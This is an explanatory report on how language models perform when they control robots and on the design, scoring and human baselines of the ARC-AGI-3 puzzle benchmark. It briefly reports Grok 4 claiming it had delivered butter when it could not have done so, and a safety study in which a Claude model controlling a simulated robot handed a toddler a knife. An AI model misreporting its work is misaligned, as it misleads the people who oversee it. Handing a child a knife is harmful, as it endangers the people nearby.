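Language models are also too slow to control a legged robot's motors in real time. Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026), in *Claude plays robotics*, estimate that this takes about 83 commands a second, or one every 12 milliseconds. A language model that answers without reasoning first gives one every 2.5 to 5 seconds, which is 200 to 400 times slower than needed. This delay wastes only a little time when the model is choosing which room to search, but it makes the model's corrections useless when the robot is falling.

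Robot builders therefore often split control between several components. *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a common three-layer design for humanoids. A model that reads text and images interprets the instruction and the scene. A vision-language-action model (VLA), trained on robot data, turns this interpretation into commands for the body. A controller then coordinates the joints.

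Early systems used the language model only for planning. In Google's SayCan (2022), the language model estimated how useful each of the robot's ready-made skills would be as the next step. A second model, trained on robot experience, estimated the chance that each skill would work in the current situation, and the robot chose the skill with the highest product of the two estimates. ALFWorld (2020) paired text-adventure versions of household chores with the same chores in a simulated 3D home, so that an agent could learn the steps in text before carrying them out.

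### The same models at both levels

*EmbodiedBench* (2025) tested 19 general models on 1,128 tasks in four simulated environments. The models chose whole steps in the household tasks and small movements in the navigation and manipulation tasks. They did much better at the household tasks than at manipulation.

Those tasks differ in more than the level of control. Berman and colleagues at Anthropic and Princeton made a closer comparison by giving the same models several ways to control the same bodies. They also paused the simulator while a model produced its answer, so slow responses could not cause a failure.

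| What the model controls | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A humanoid's motors | Stand up from the floor | No model succeeded |
| The movements of a robot arm's gripper | Kitchen tasks, such as putting a plate on the stove | 0% to 5.5%, depending on the model |
| The speed and direction of a four-legged robot, with a ready-made program moving the legs | Eleven navigation tasks | Best average of 54 out of 100 |

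The models mostly failed at low-level control even with unlimited time, so speed was only part of the problem. They also aimed poorly. When the testers gave them a cursor that reported the object and distance at any point in the camera image, Claude Mythos Preview's success rate on ten of the kitchen tasks rose from 6% to 32%. With walking robots, a compass helped most, because the models often lost track of which way they were facing, much as they got lost in text adventures.

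Giving the model a VLA helped far more. The VLA proposed each movement of the arm, and the language model could accept, change or replace it. But on familiar tasks, every combination did worse than the VLA alone, because the language models overruled good proposals. The language models were more useful on three new tasks that the VLA never completed alone, where Mythos Preview solved a substantial share.

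Models also struggled to navigate when a ready-made program handled the walking. On a real four-legged robot, none completed one loop of an office corridor. Grok 4.1 Fast sent the robot charging at its target's reflection in a glass door until the testers stopped it.

### Passing the butter

*Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) removed almost all low-level control from the model's job. The robot is a small wheeled base with a camera and no arms, and its own software builds maps, plans paths and avoids obstacles. At each turn, the model picks a tool, such as driving a certain distance, rotating, taking a photo, going to a point on the map or sending someone a message. The full task is to deliver butter in an office, and the testers also divided it into five smaller tasks.

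| Task | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the delivered packages | 100% | 100% | 60% | 100% |
| Work out which bag holds the butter | 40% | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| Notice that the recipient has moved, and ask where they are | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Wait until the recipient confirms the pick-up | 20% | 20% | 20% | 67% |
| Plan a long route in stages of up to 4 metres | 40% | 60% | 0% | 100% |
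| Do the whole delivery | 40% | 40% | 40% | 100% |
| Average | 40% | 37% | 30% | 95% |

The human scores come from three people who operated the robot through a web page with the same tools as the models, without knowing the tasks or the layout beforehand. That makes the comparison fairly even, but the sample is small.

Each model made only five attempts per task, so Gemini's lead over Claude is a single success in 30 attempts. Sharrock and colleagues attribute Claude's 60% on route planning to luck, because the models kept choosing points in a straight line through walls, and repeated failed attempts sometimes made the robot drift around the corner.

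These failures have little to do with motor skill. Grok 4, for example, announced that it had delivered the butter and returned to its charger six seconds later, too soon for anyone to have taken the butter. General models in 2025 were therefore unreliable even at the high-level job that their training should have suited them for.

Google's Gemini ER 1.5, which has extra training in reasoning about physical space, scored only 27%. Sharrock and colleagues concluded that such training does not improve practical intelligence much. The comparison is weak evidence for this, because they suspected that Gemini ER 1.5, judging by its speed, might be built on the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash rather than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

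### A humanoid plays the piano

Newer models did much better with a body that was harder to control. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, had them control a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, two three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each model receives a short objective and works in a coding harness, where it can write and run programs to move the robot. A program can send many commands without waiting for a new reply from the model, which partly solves the speed problem.

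The test has ten tasks:

| Task | What counts as success |
|---|---|
| Toy piano | The last keys pressed match the given melody |
| Chess | The board shows Black's checkmate in one move |
| Abacus | The beads show the correct sum |
| Box | The box rests on the right shelf |
| Dishwasher | The dish rests in the rack |
| Laundry | Every piece is in the washing machine |
| Conveyor | The part sits fully in place on a cart |
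| Coffee | At least 150 ml of water goes through the filter, with at most 5% spilled |
| Plants | Every pot gets at least 60 ml, with at most 20% spilled |
| Walking | The robot reaches its goal without moving a package |

The model first practises each task five times, in a new scene each time, and keeps only the notes and code it wrote. It then plays ten scored episodes in other rooms, with different lighting, layouts and details such as the melody. Every scored episode starts with the same saved notes and code. The model therefore gets more preparation than in a zero-shot test.

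GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 episodes, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. With partial credit for unfinished tasks, their scores were 71.0, 57.5 and 53.7.

Of Astra's 61 successes, 40 came from the piano, abacus, conveyor and walking tasks, where it succeeded every time. It succeeded in 21 of 60 episodes in the other six tasks. No model got any laundry into the machine, and all the models together put only five dishes in the rack in 90 episodes. A piano key stays in place and needs one press, whereas laundry changes shape when the robot grips it and a plate has to go into a narrow slot at the right angle.

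Every model, including the weaker ones, succeeded in every walking episode. A few months earlier, Berman and colleagues had found no model that could make the same type of humanoid stand up. Getting up from the floor is harder than staying upright, but such uniform success suggests that ready-made software handled most of the balance and leg movements. If so, the walking task mainly tests whether the model can choose a route.

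### Real robots and robot-trained models

A simulator can make contact, friction and camera images cleaner than they are in reality, so results from physical robots matter more. The robotics company XDOF runs a test called Ember-0, in which models control two-armed robots in 16 tasks, with 30 attempts at each. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 41.2% of attempts, up from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. The newer model also unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had managed in 143 earlier attempts.

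Results depend heavily on the choice of tasks. Robots' Last Exam, a test from the same month, uses workplace scenarios such as making milk tea, making coffee and working as a cashier. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 both scored zero at physical manipulation, according to 新浪科技's *具身操控双双封0！这份考卷把Fable、Astra丢进真实职场「做奶茶、打咖啡、当收银」* (2026).

The usual alternative is to train a model on robot data. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of a set of household challenges describes how a person steers the robot by remote control through the same task hundreds of times, and a model learns from the recordings. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2, which Parada (2026) introduced in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, is one such robot model and controls a humanoid from its feet to its fingertips. It can adapt to a new machine in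 a few hours, but DeepMind's figures show that it is still slow and clumsy at the most delicate tasks, according to The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*.

RoboColiseum, a set of simulated tests, directly compares general models with robot-trained ones. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* reports that four general models beat the robot-trained ones at following instructions and spatial understanding. All four lost to Paimon, a robot-trained model, at general manipulation, such as opening doors and pouring. These results show the same division between high-level and low-level control, though the gap has narrowed.

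In RoboColiseum, a model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it badly, a failure that resembles the knowing-doing gap. When the testers added a hint to hold the pot by its handles, the model lifted it with both hands. It could therefore carry out the right grip but did not choose it without the hint.

*The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks language models first and second in Playground's index of robot benchmarks, ahead of every model built for robot control. The index combines many tests, and Playground also says that most tasks on real robots remain unsolved and that robots are still slow.

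High-level control, in which a model chooses from ready-made movements, is easier only if the right movement is available and the model has enough information to choose it. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on a real two-armed robot. The model succeeded 25% of the time on a simple test when it chose from movements described in words, but 90% of the time on a harder test when it controlled the movements itself from camera images. This is probably because a description such as "reach left" leaves out exactly where the object is.

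General models can control a body without hundreds of recorded demonstrations for each new task. They are still expensive and slow. Toropov paid about $5 per episode and had to adjust the setup for delays. As with games, developers may have trained the models on relevant material, such as robot recordings or simulated bodies.

### Do good scores in grid worlds carry over to bodies?

The robot tests above don't compare the same models in grid worlds and in bodies, so they can't show whether a model that does well in one will do well in the other. LMAct made that comparison on a small scale. Of five models from 2024, Gemini 1.5 Pro was the worst at walking to a target on a grid and the best at making a simulated cheetah run. This suggests that skill in grid worlds may not carry over to low-level control, but five models and one running task are too few to be sure.

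A connection is more plausible for high-level control, because an agent in either setting has to explore, remember where things are and notice when a plan has failed. ALFWorld reported that agents that first learned chores in text handled new situations better than agents trained only in the 3D home. This supports training agents in text, but it doesn't show that a model's score in one world predicts its score in the other. The idea behind ARC-AGI-3's scoring comes from a metric for robot navigation, but that isn't evidence of a shared ability either.

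The best reason for caution is a safety study, *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026), which gave five Claude models six everyday situations, first as written scenarios and then through a simulated robot they controlled. The models nearly always behaved well in writing. With the robot, they often misunderstood their surroundings, and Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The study used situations designed to expose failures, so these rates are a poor guide to ordinary use. But the results show that a model can handle a situation described in writing and fail when it has to recognise the same situation through a camera. Like written scenarios, grid worlds spare the model much of this recognition, by giving it exact cells or coordinates.

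There is some informal evidence that skill at computer tasks transfers to robots. *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's skill at 3D modelling led people to wonder whether it could control robots. An OpenAI employee then had it paint the Golden Gate Bridge with a cheap robot arm, and the results were impressive after five iterations. But a model that improves at nearly everything will often do well at both tasks, even if the two skills are not specially related. A proper test would run a few dozen models on both grid worlds and robots, and check whether grid-world scores predict robot scores better than, say, coding scores do.

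## How does ARC-AGI-3 work, and what is a score measured against?

ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 puzzle games, which ARC Prize calls environments. Each game takes place on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and has several levels, which the player must pass in order. At every turn, the player sees the grid, sometimes after a short animation, and takes one action. The game does not advance until the player acts. The player can press one of five keys, undo or click on any cell, but each game uses only some of these actions.

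Players are told which actions are available, but not what they do or how to win. Each game has a four-character code instead of a public name, because a descriptive name could give away the goal.

### A newcomer plays ls20

ls20 is one of the 25 games that anyone can play online. Banwait (2026), in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, describes its opening screen object by object. A blue and orange square, five cells wide, stands on a floor of tiles of the same size. Above it is a black box with a small blue shape inside, and elsewhere on the floor there is a white and grey plus sign. Near the edge of the screen are a larger blue shape, a yellow bar and three small red squares. No text explains which of these the player controls.

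Most people would probably start by pressing an arrow key. "Up" moves the square one tile and shortens the yellow bar, so after one press the player knows what they control and can guess that moves are limited. If the bar runs out, the level restarts. The red squares show the player's lives. Stepping onto the plus, six moves from the start, changes the larger blue shape, which is a copy of the one in the box, twice the size and at first turned the wrong way. When the two match, the player can enter the box from below and finish the level.

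This first level involves all four abilities that ARC-AGI-3 targets. The player explores by pressing keys and stepping on things, and models the game by working out that the plus changes the shape. The player also sets a goal by deciding that the two shapes should match, and plans a route that reaches the plus and then the box before the bar runs out. The score does not separate these abilities. A model gets zero for the level whether it never connects the two shapes or connects them but keeps running out of moves.

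Later levels build on the first. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) describes the 2025 preview version of ls20. Its second level added pellets that refill the bar, its third required the right colour as well as the right shape, and its eighth showed only part of the map. The current version has seven levels. In ARC Prize's tests, six of the 13 people who tried it finished all seven.

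### What a game may contain

Like the older puzzles, the games must rely only on Core Knowledge. According to the paper *ARC-AGI-3*, the designers ban letters, numbers, pictures of real things such as keys or flowers, and conventions such as green for "go".

Cultural knowledge is hard to remove completely, though. Anyone who has played video games is likely to recognise a shrinking bar as a time limit and three identical squares as lives. In *ARC-AGI 3 2025 July Demo*, Sawtell-Rickson (2025) describes a program written to play the preview version of ls20. A person could easily guess that a row of dots in the corner counted the remaining steps, but Sawtell-Rickson had to build this into the program. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about video games, so such conventions probably help them too.

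The designers consider two games too similar if one program could solve both and be at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. For example, if each game needs a 100-line program, a joint program of 100 lines or fewer would show that they are too similar. Two games with a 120-line joint program would pass, even though their solutions would share most of their logic, so the test excludes near-copies but allows related games.

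Each game must have at least six levels and more than one mechanic. The first level is an easy tutorial, and later levels get harder by making the player combine what they have learned, not just by making the same maze bigger. A person should be able to finish the whole game in about 20 minutes.

### Keeping out lucky players

A preview in July 2025 showed that agents could pass some levels by luck. Rudakov and colleagues found that a player choosing actions at random passed six levels across three private preview games, with at most 4,000 actions per game. An entry that used GPT-4.1 to write code for playing the games passed five.

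ARC Prize now tests every game with random play before accepting it. One check runs a random player for up to 50,000 steps to catch levels that a player could pass by accident. Another runs for a million steps, and a game passes only if the random player beats no level after the first. The developers also map the states that a player can reach in a level and the actions that connect them, and use this map to estimate a random player's chance of winning, which must be no more than 1 in 10,000.

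The chance of a lucky win on the first level of ls20 is exactly 1 in 355, well above that limit. *ARC-AGI-3* accepts occasional lucky wins on tutorial levels, so the limit apparently applies only to later ones. Such a win adds little to the score, because the first level of a seven-level game contributes at most about 4% of the game's total.

These checks don't stop a systematic search. Rudakov and colleagues wrote a program that uses no language model and isn't trained in advance. It records every state it has seen and moves toward the nearest action it hasn't tried. In eight-hour runs, it passed a median of 30 of the 52 preview levels, though it did poorly on levels with very many possible states.

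ARC Prize relies on its scoring to discount such methods. In the official results, listed in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025), a bug hindered the search program, which passed 12 levels in 278,158 actions and scored 3.64%. The GPT-4.1 entry passed only five levels but scored 8.04% because it needed only 11,890 actions.

### Three sets of games

| Set | Games | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Public | 25 | Shows people and developers what the games are like |
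| Semi-private | 55 | Tests companies' models through their online interfaces |
| Fully private | 55 | Decides the offline competition |

ARC-AGI-2 had roughly ten public tasks for each private one, which gave developers plenty of material to train on. ARC-AGI-3 has more than four private games for each public one. The private games are also harder and use mostly different mechanics, so practice on the public set should help less.

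The official leaderboard excludes scores on the public set. To show how little these scores can mean, ARC Prize released a program that gets 100% on the public set by replaying human games. However, outside researchers usually have only this set to work with, and it is the only one for which ARC Prize has released its human data.

### From actions to a score

The score is called Relative Human Action Efficiency, or RHAE, pronounced "ray". It depends on how many levels the agent completes and how many actions it takes.

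ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* defines an action as a turn in which the agent submits a command, move or input that affects the state of the game. Reasoning, tool calls and retries inside the agent don't count, so an agent could simulate thousands of moves in its own code and be scored only on those it submits to the game. A reset changes the game, so it should count as an action, and the instructions to agents in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) state that it does.

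The definition is less clear about actions that change nothing, such as walking into a wall. In its preview, ARC Prize described one agent as using nearly 350 moves on clicks that had no result, which suggests that such actions count too.

For each level *l*, *ARC-AGI-3* compares the agent's number of actions *a* with a human baseline *h*:

$$S_l = \min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h_l}{a_l}\right)^2$$

The baseline for a level is the median number of actions taken by people who completed it on their first try at the game. If the number of people is even, ARC Prize uses the higher of the two middle counts, so with four people the baseline is the third-lowest count.

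A level that the agent doesn't complete scores zero. The score for a game with *n* levels, of which the agent completes the first *k*, is:

$$E = \min\left(\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l},\ \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l\,S_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l}\right)$$

The second fraction is a weighted average in which level 1 counts once, level 2 twice and so on. The first fraction is a cap, equal to the weighted share of levels the agent completed. The final result is the average of *E* over all games in a set.

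Suppose an agent plays a game with five levels. It matches the human baseline on the first level, takes twice as many actions as the baseline on each of the next two, and gets stuck on the fourth.

| Level | Human baseline | Agent's actions | Level score | Weight | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 30 | 60 | 0.25 | 3 | 0.75 |
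| 4 | 40 | Not completed | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | 50 | Not reached | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Total | | | | 15 | 2.25 |

The agent has passed 60% of the levels, but its score for the game is 2.25/15, or 15%. The cap of (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%, does not affect this score. If the agent had played all three levels at human pace, it would have scored the full 40%. If it had finished the whole game, still at half the human pace from level 2 onwards, it would have scored only 30%.

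### The reasons behind the formula

ARC Prize took inspiration for RHAE from Success weighted by Path Length (SPL), a measure from robot navigation. A robot scores zero if it doesn't reach its target. If it does, its score is the length of the shortest possible path divided by the length of the path it took, so a robot that travels 20 metres when 10 would have been enough scores 0.5. RHAE squares this ratio and replaces the shortest path with a human's first attempt. This is a fairer comparison for an unfamiliar game, because any newcomer has to use some actions to find out how the game works.

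Squaring penalizes inefficiency more heavily. ARC Prize considers the unsquared score of 50% too generous for an agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline. Squaring lowers that score to 25%, and an agent that takes ten times as many actions as the baseline gets 1%.

Comparing each level separately keeps long levels from dominating the score. In the public game vc33, the first level takes people fewer than five actions and the sixth takes about 50. If ARC Prize counted actions over the whole game, a slightly inefficient sixth level would outweigh a very inefficient first one. Later levels do get more weight, because they require the player to combine earlier discoveries.

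The limit of 1.15 stops an unusual shortcut from dominating the score. If people needed 20 actions and an agent finished in two, the ratio would be 10, and its square would be 100. The cap on the whole game stops an agent from using high scores on early levels to make up for missing later ones.

ARC Prize also stops an agent once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level, because full runs of a leading model can cost tens of thousands of dollars. *ARC-AGI-3* calls the effect on scores negligible. That is right for the level itself, where the agent would have scored less than 4% even if it had finished. But the agent also can't reach later levels, so it loses any points it might have earned there.

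An agent that took six times the human number of actions on level 1 of a five-level game and then played at human pace would score about 94% without the cutoff, but zero with it. Such an agent is plausible, because ARC Prize later observed that once a leading model understands a game, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do. The cutoff may therefore have lowered the scores of agents that start slowly by more than the paper suggests, though only reruns without it could show how much.

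### Where the rules are unclear, and how they changed

The paper's equation for a level's score limits the ratio to 1.15 before squaring it, which allows a maximum of 1.15², or about 132%, but its text gives the maximum as 115%. ARC Prize's current documentation also gives 1.15 as the maximum for a level, and Banwait squares the ratio before applying the limit.

This order is probably the intended one. The difference matters only for an agent that beats the baseline on some levels and falls short of it on others. Suppose an agent easily beats the baseline on the first four of five levels, then takes 1.4 times the human number of actions on the last. It scores about 94% for the game if the maximum per level is 115%, but 100% if the maximum is 132%, because its surplus on the early levels then makes up for the last one.

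The paper also sets the number of levels at five, although its design rules require at least six. *Schema* (2026), which tests an agent on the public games, counts 183 levels across the 25 games, with at least six in each. The five is probably a leftover, since the documentation uses five levels only as an example and *Schema* gives the formula for any number of levels. The score in the worked example depends on this number, though, and the same play would score only 8% in a seven-level game such as ls20.

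When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the baseline was the second-best of ten first-time players, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, and a level could earn at most 100%. On April 14, ARC Prize changed the baseline to the median player and raised the limit to 115%, according to its *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026).

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives two reasons. First, in at least one level, players had to make an early choice blindly, and the wrong choice could rule out the shortest solution, so one lucky player could set a baseline that others had little chance of matching. Second, a player who beat the baseline by a wide margin on every level but one still scored below 100%, because strong results on the other levels could not make up for the weak one.

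ARC Prize says the net effect is half a percentage point for both people and AI, but shows no calculation. That seems small for people. If the second-best player needed 10 actions on a level and the median player needed 15, the median player's score on that level would rise from 44% to 100%. ARC Prize updated 15 of the 25 public games at the same time, so public scores from before and after may not be strictly comparable.

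### Who the humans were

ARC Prize tested members of the public at a centre in San Francisco, several times a week. Participants earned $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they finished. They had a range of jobs and educational backgrounds, and ARC Prize did not select them for skill at puzzles. They got the same short prompt as the models and had one attempt at each game, though they could restart a level. Staff asked them to wrap up after 20 minutes on a game and made them stop after 30.

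*ARC-AGI-3* reports 486 participants, 414 candidate games, 2,893 attempts and about 428 hours of play in total. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports 458 participants, and neither source explains the difference.

About ten people tried each game that made it into the benchmark, and at least two of them, working independently, had to finish every level. If fewer did, the game went back to its developer, who could see from the replays where people got stuck.

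This rule gives good evidence that people can solve every game, but it lets in some games that are hard for most people. A game that only one person in ten could finish would have a 26% chance of passing with ten testers. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed* makes the same point about ARC-AGI-2, which had a similar rule. The more hard games the designers tested, the more would have passed by luck.

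The study also left out some people who gave up. It counted an attempt only if it lasted more than 30 actions, and ARC Prize excluded sessions in which someone rushed through the games with little effort. Participants went through about nine games each, but the paper records only about six attempts per person. If the exclusions explain much of that difference, the recorded success rates are higher than they would be if every attempt counted.

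### What "humans score 100%" means

ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported the launch results as "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%." The AI figure is an average RHAE score, but the human figure means only that at least two people finished each game. Players didn't have to finish every game or play efficiently.

These are the human results for some of the public games:

| Game | Levels | People who tried | People who finished |
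|---|---|---|---|
| r11l | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| tu93 | 9 | 13 | 9 |
| ls20 | 7 | 13 | 6 |
| ft09 | 6 | 10 | 4 |
| g50t | 7 | 14 | 3 |
| sp80 | 6 | 12 | 2 |
| bp35 | 9 | 14 | 2 |
| All 25 public games | 183 | 342 attempts | 145 attempts |

Players finished the game in only 42% of attempts, but many of the others came close. For example, at least ten of the 14 people who tried bp35 passed six or more of its nine levels. Across the public set, people completed 1,614 levels, about 63% of the total if everyone had finished every game. ARC Prize describes the private games as significantly harder, so success rates there may well be lower.

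OpenAI estimates from ARC Prize's game logs that an average person would score 48% on the public set, using the same scale as for AI. It doesn't show its calculation, but the figure is plausible. In the game ls20, for example, six of the 13 people finished, two passed five levels, one passed two and the other four passed at most one. Even if all of them had been extremely efficient, the cap on each person's score would limit their average to 56%. Many also took more actions than the baseline, which lowers the average further.

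momom2, in *momom2's shortform*, arrives at a wider range of 40% to 80%, after reading human scores off ARC Prize's graphs with help from Claude. OpenAI has an interest in a low human figure, since it makes its own models look better, but the published logs would let others check its estimate.

A model that scores 48% on the public set is therefore about level with the average tester. The models of March 2026 averaged 0.26%. They were tested on the harder semi-private games, but the difference in difficulty could hardly explain such a large gap between them and people. ARC Prize was right that people were far ahead at launch, but "humans score 100%" greatly exaggerated how well a typical person does.

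### Is the baseline fair?

ARC Prize has a good reason to use only people who completed a level. RHAE compares how many actions it took to complete the level, and people who gave up have no such number. An average score counts those people as zero, so it partly measures their patience. Half of the unsuccessful attempts lasted less than six minutes, although participants had at least 20 minutes. Participants earned $5 for each game they finished, so it could make sense to abandon a confusing game and try an easier one.

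The choice also fits ARC Prize's definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It makes sense to measure how efficiently humans acquire a skill by looking at people who acquired it. The baseline is the median of ordinary people's first attempts, so it doesn't demand exceptional play.

However, the people who complete the last level are no longer a typical group. In ls20, six people finished level 7, so the baseline is the fourth-best result among the 13 who started. In bp35, only two people finished the last level, so the baseline is the slower one's result. With so few people, one player's luck can change the baseline a lot.

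The baseline also combines the results of different people. If the levels have equal weight, someone who takes 20% fewer actions than the baseline on half of them and 20% more on the other half scores about 92%, because the squared penalty for the slow levels is larger than the bonus for the fast ones, which are capped at 115%. A person who finishes every level at about the typical pace can therefore score below 100%.

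momom2 goes further and compares the benchmark's headline claim to p-hacking, which means choosing an analysis to get the desired result. That is too harsh. ARC Prize published its formula and later relaxed the baseline, and the gap at launch would have been enormous under any reasonable scoring rule.

momom2's other complaint is stronger: the score is informative mainly when a model is close to human performance. Suppose a model completes every level but takes eight times as many actions as people. Its score is under 2%. Halving its actions raises the score only to about 6%, but halving them twice more takes it to 25% and then 100%. Steady progress in efficiency can therefore look like a sudden breakthrough.

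The baseline is lenient in one respect. Participants earned money for finishing games, not for using few actions, so they had little reason to think carefully before each move. On many levels, the best human player also used far fewer actions than the median. ARC Prize reports that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, which shows that the model was more efficient than typical successful newcomers, but not necessarily more efficient than the best of them.

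The conditions also differed for people and models. Both received the same cells, which ARC Prize describes as the same information, but people saw a coloured picture while models got text. Banwait considers the text format the main obstacle for models. People had a time limit but no limit on actions.

Publishing the human testers' RHAE scores next to the models' would resolve much of the dispute over the baseline, because readers could see how many people a model outperforms on each game, including those who never finished. ARC Prize has already done this for the public game re86, in a chart showing the score of each person's attempt.

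## How did models go from under 1% to solving most of ARC-AGI-3 in 2026?

When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3 on March 25, 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score of the models it tested, 0.50%, according to the trade publication R&D World. Models from Google, OpenAI and xAI scored closer to zero. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 81.2%.

These are scores on the semi-private games in the Standard harness, where a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write:

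| Date in 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March 25 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| Spring | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| Spring | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18% |
| June 1 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| July 9 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July 24 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September 2 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
| October 13 | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% |
| November 9 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% |
| November 17 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% |

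The last three scores come from press coverage of ARC Prize's December 4 results. ARC Prize's score table has higher numbers for the same models, such as 100% for GPT-6.2 and 97.72% for Fable 5.2, because it includes runs in the Provider Adapter harness. Mixing these scores with ones from the Standard harness makes the rise look steeper than it was. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% in the Provider Adapter with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% in the Standard harness.

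The tests also became more expensive. The Opus 4.8 run cost about $10,000, and GPT-6 Astra's best Standard run cost $26,098, or about $475 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. Astra's best run used the highest reasoning effort but was its cheapest in the Standard harness. With reasoning switched off, Astra scored 35.2% and cost $49,791. This is probably because a model that understands a game sooner needs fewer turns, and each turn is another paid request.

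### Did the test get easier?

ARC Prize changed the test at least twice during the year. It estimated that April's new scoring rules moved scores by half a percentage point. That could change the ranking of the spring models, but it is much smaller than the later gains.

The second change was to the prompt. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that the original prompt only implied that a model's reply would carry over to the next turn. Many models wrote down their thoughts anyway, but GPT and Gemini models tended to reply with only an action, such as "ACTION1", which left them with almost no memory. From June, ARC Prize told models explicitly that they could carry text forward. It did not retest the six earlier models because that would have cost an estimated $40,000.

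GPT-5.5's score of 0.43% may therefore be too low, and some of the rise from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol may come from the new prompt. But the old prompt can't explain why every model did so badly in the spring, because the Claude models were already writing notes and also scored 0.5% or less.

Budgets changed too. The cost of testing Opus 4.8 exceeded ARC Prize's $10,000 limit, and the foundation said it would set a firm limit per game. By September it was spending up to five times as much on a single run of Astra, so later models may have been able to play for longer. Effort settings also varied. According to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), the foundation had time to test Opus 5 only at its High setting, where it scored 30.2%. It might have scored higher at a Max setting.

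None of these changes comes close to explaining a rise from 0.5% to 81.2%. The scores from June to November mostly reflect different models in the same harness.

### How models failed in the spring

In *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize reviewed 160 replays and the models' written reasoning. Its staff wrote a correct strategy for each public game, had coding agents compare the models' reasoning with it, and checked the findings by hand. They found three common kinds of failure.

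The most common failure was identifying what an action did without working out how to use it to solve the game. In the game cd82, the player has to recreate a picture shown in the corner by rotating a bucket to the correct orientation and dipping it in paint. Opus 4.7 had identified the action that rotated the bucket by its fourth step and had observed another action pour paint by its sixth, but it never combined the two observations, and it scored zero.

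Models also mistook the games for familiar ones. In ls20, where the player changes a shape until it matches another, GPT-5.5 mistook the game for Breakout, the arcade game in which a ball knocks out bricks, and used its moves to test ideas that only made sense there. In other runs, models mistook games for Tetris, Frogger, Pong or Sokoban. ARC Prize had tried to keep cultural knowledge out of the games, and in these cases that knowledge hurt the models' play.

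The third failure was winning a level with a false idea of how the game worked. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of ka59 in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. That level could be won despite the mistake, but the second required pushing objects and matching shapes. Opus 4.7 kept clicking on targets to "fill" them and never recovered. It scored 2.04% on the game.

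The two models had nearly the same score but different weaknesses. Opus 4.7 settled quickly on a theory and stuck to it even when the theory was wrong. GPT-5.5 often mentioned the right idea but didn't commit to it. In ar25, where two objects move as mirror images, GPT-5.5 named the mirror effect but then considered Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi. The evidence on GPT-5.5 is a little weaker because the model didn't return its reasoning in the normal test. ARC Prize had to rerun it in a special mode with prompts for explanations, which may have changed how it played.

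### The same trouble, a few levels later

Opus 4.8 scored only 1.5%, but its replays already differed from those of Opus 4.7. In the game dc22, Opus 4.7 never identified which object it controlled, even after 295 actions and 17 restarts. Opus 4.8 had found by frame 30 that switches connected the parts of a maze, and it passed the first three levels. On the fourth, it spent about 490 actions going through five theories that contradicted one another.

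ARC Prize's other example is less reliable. ARC Prize reports that Opus 4.8 found the mirror rule in ar25 by frame 5 and passed the first level in 24 actions, while Opus 4.7 took 136 actions and never stated the rule. But ARC Prize had earlier credited Opus 4.7 with reading the mirrored movement correctly by step 4.

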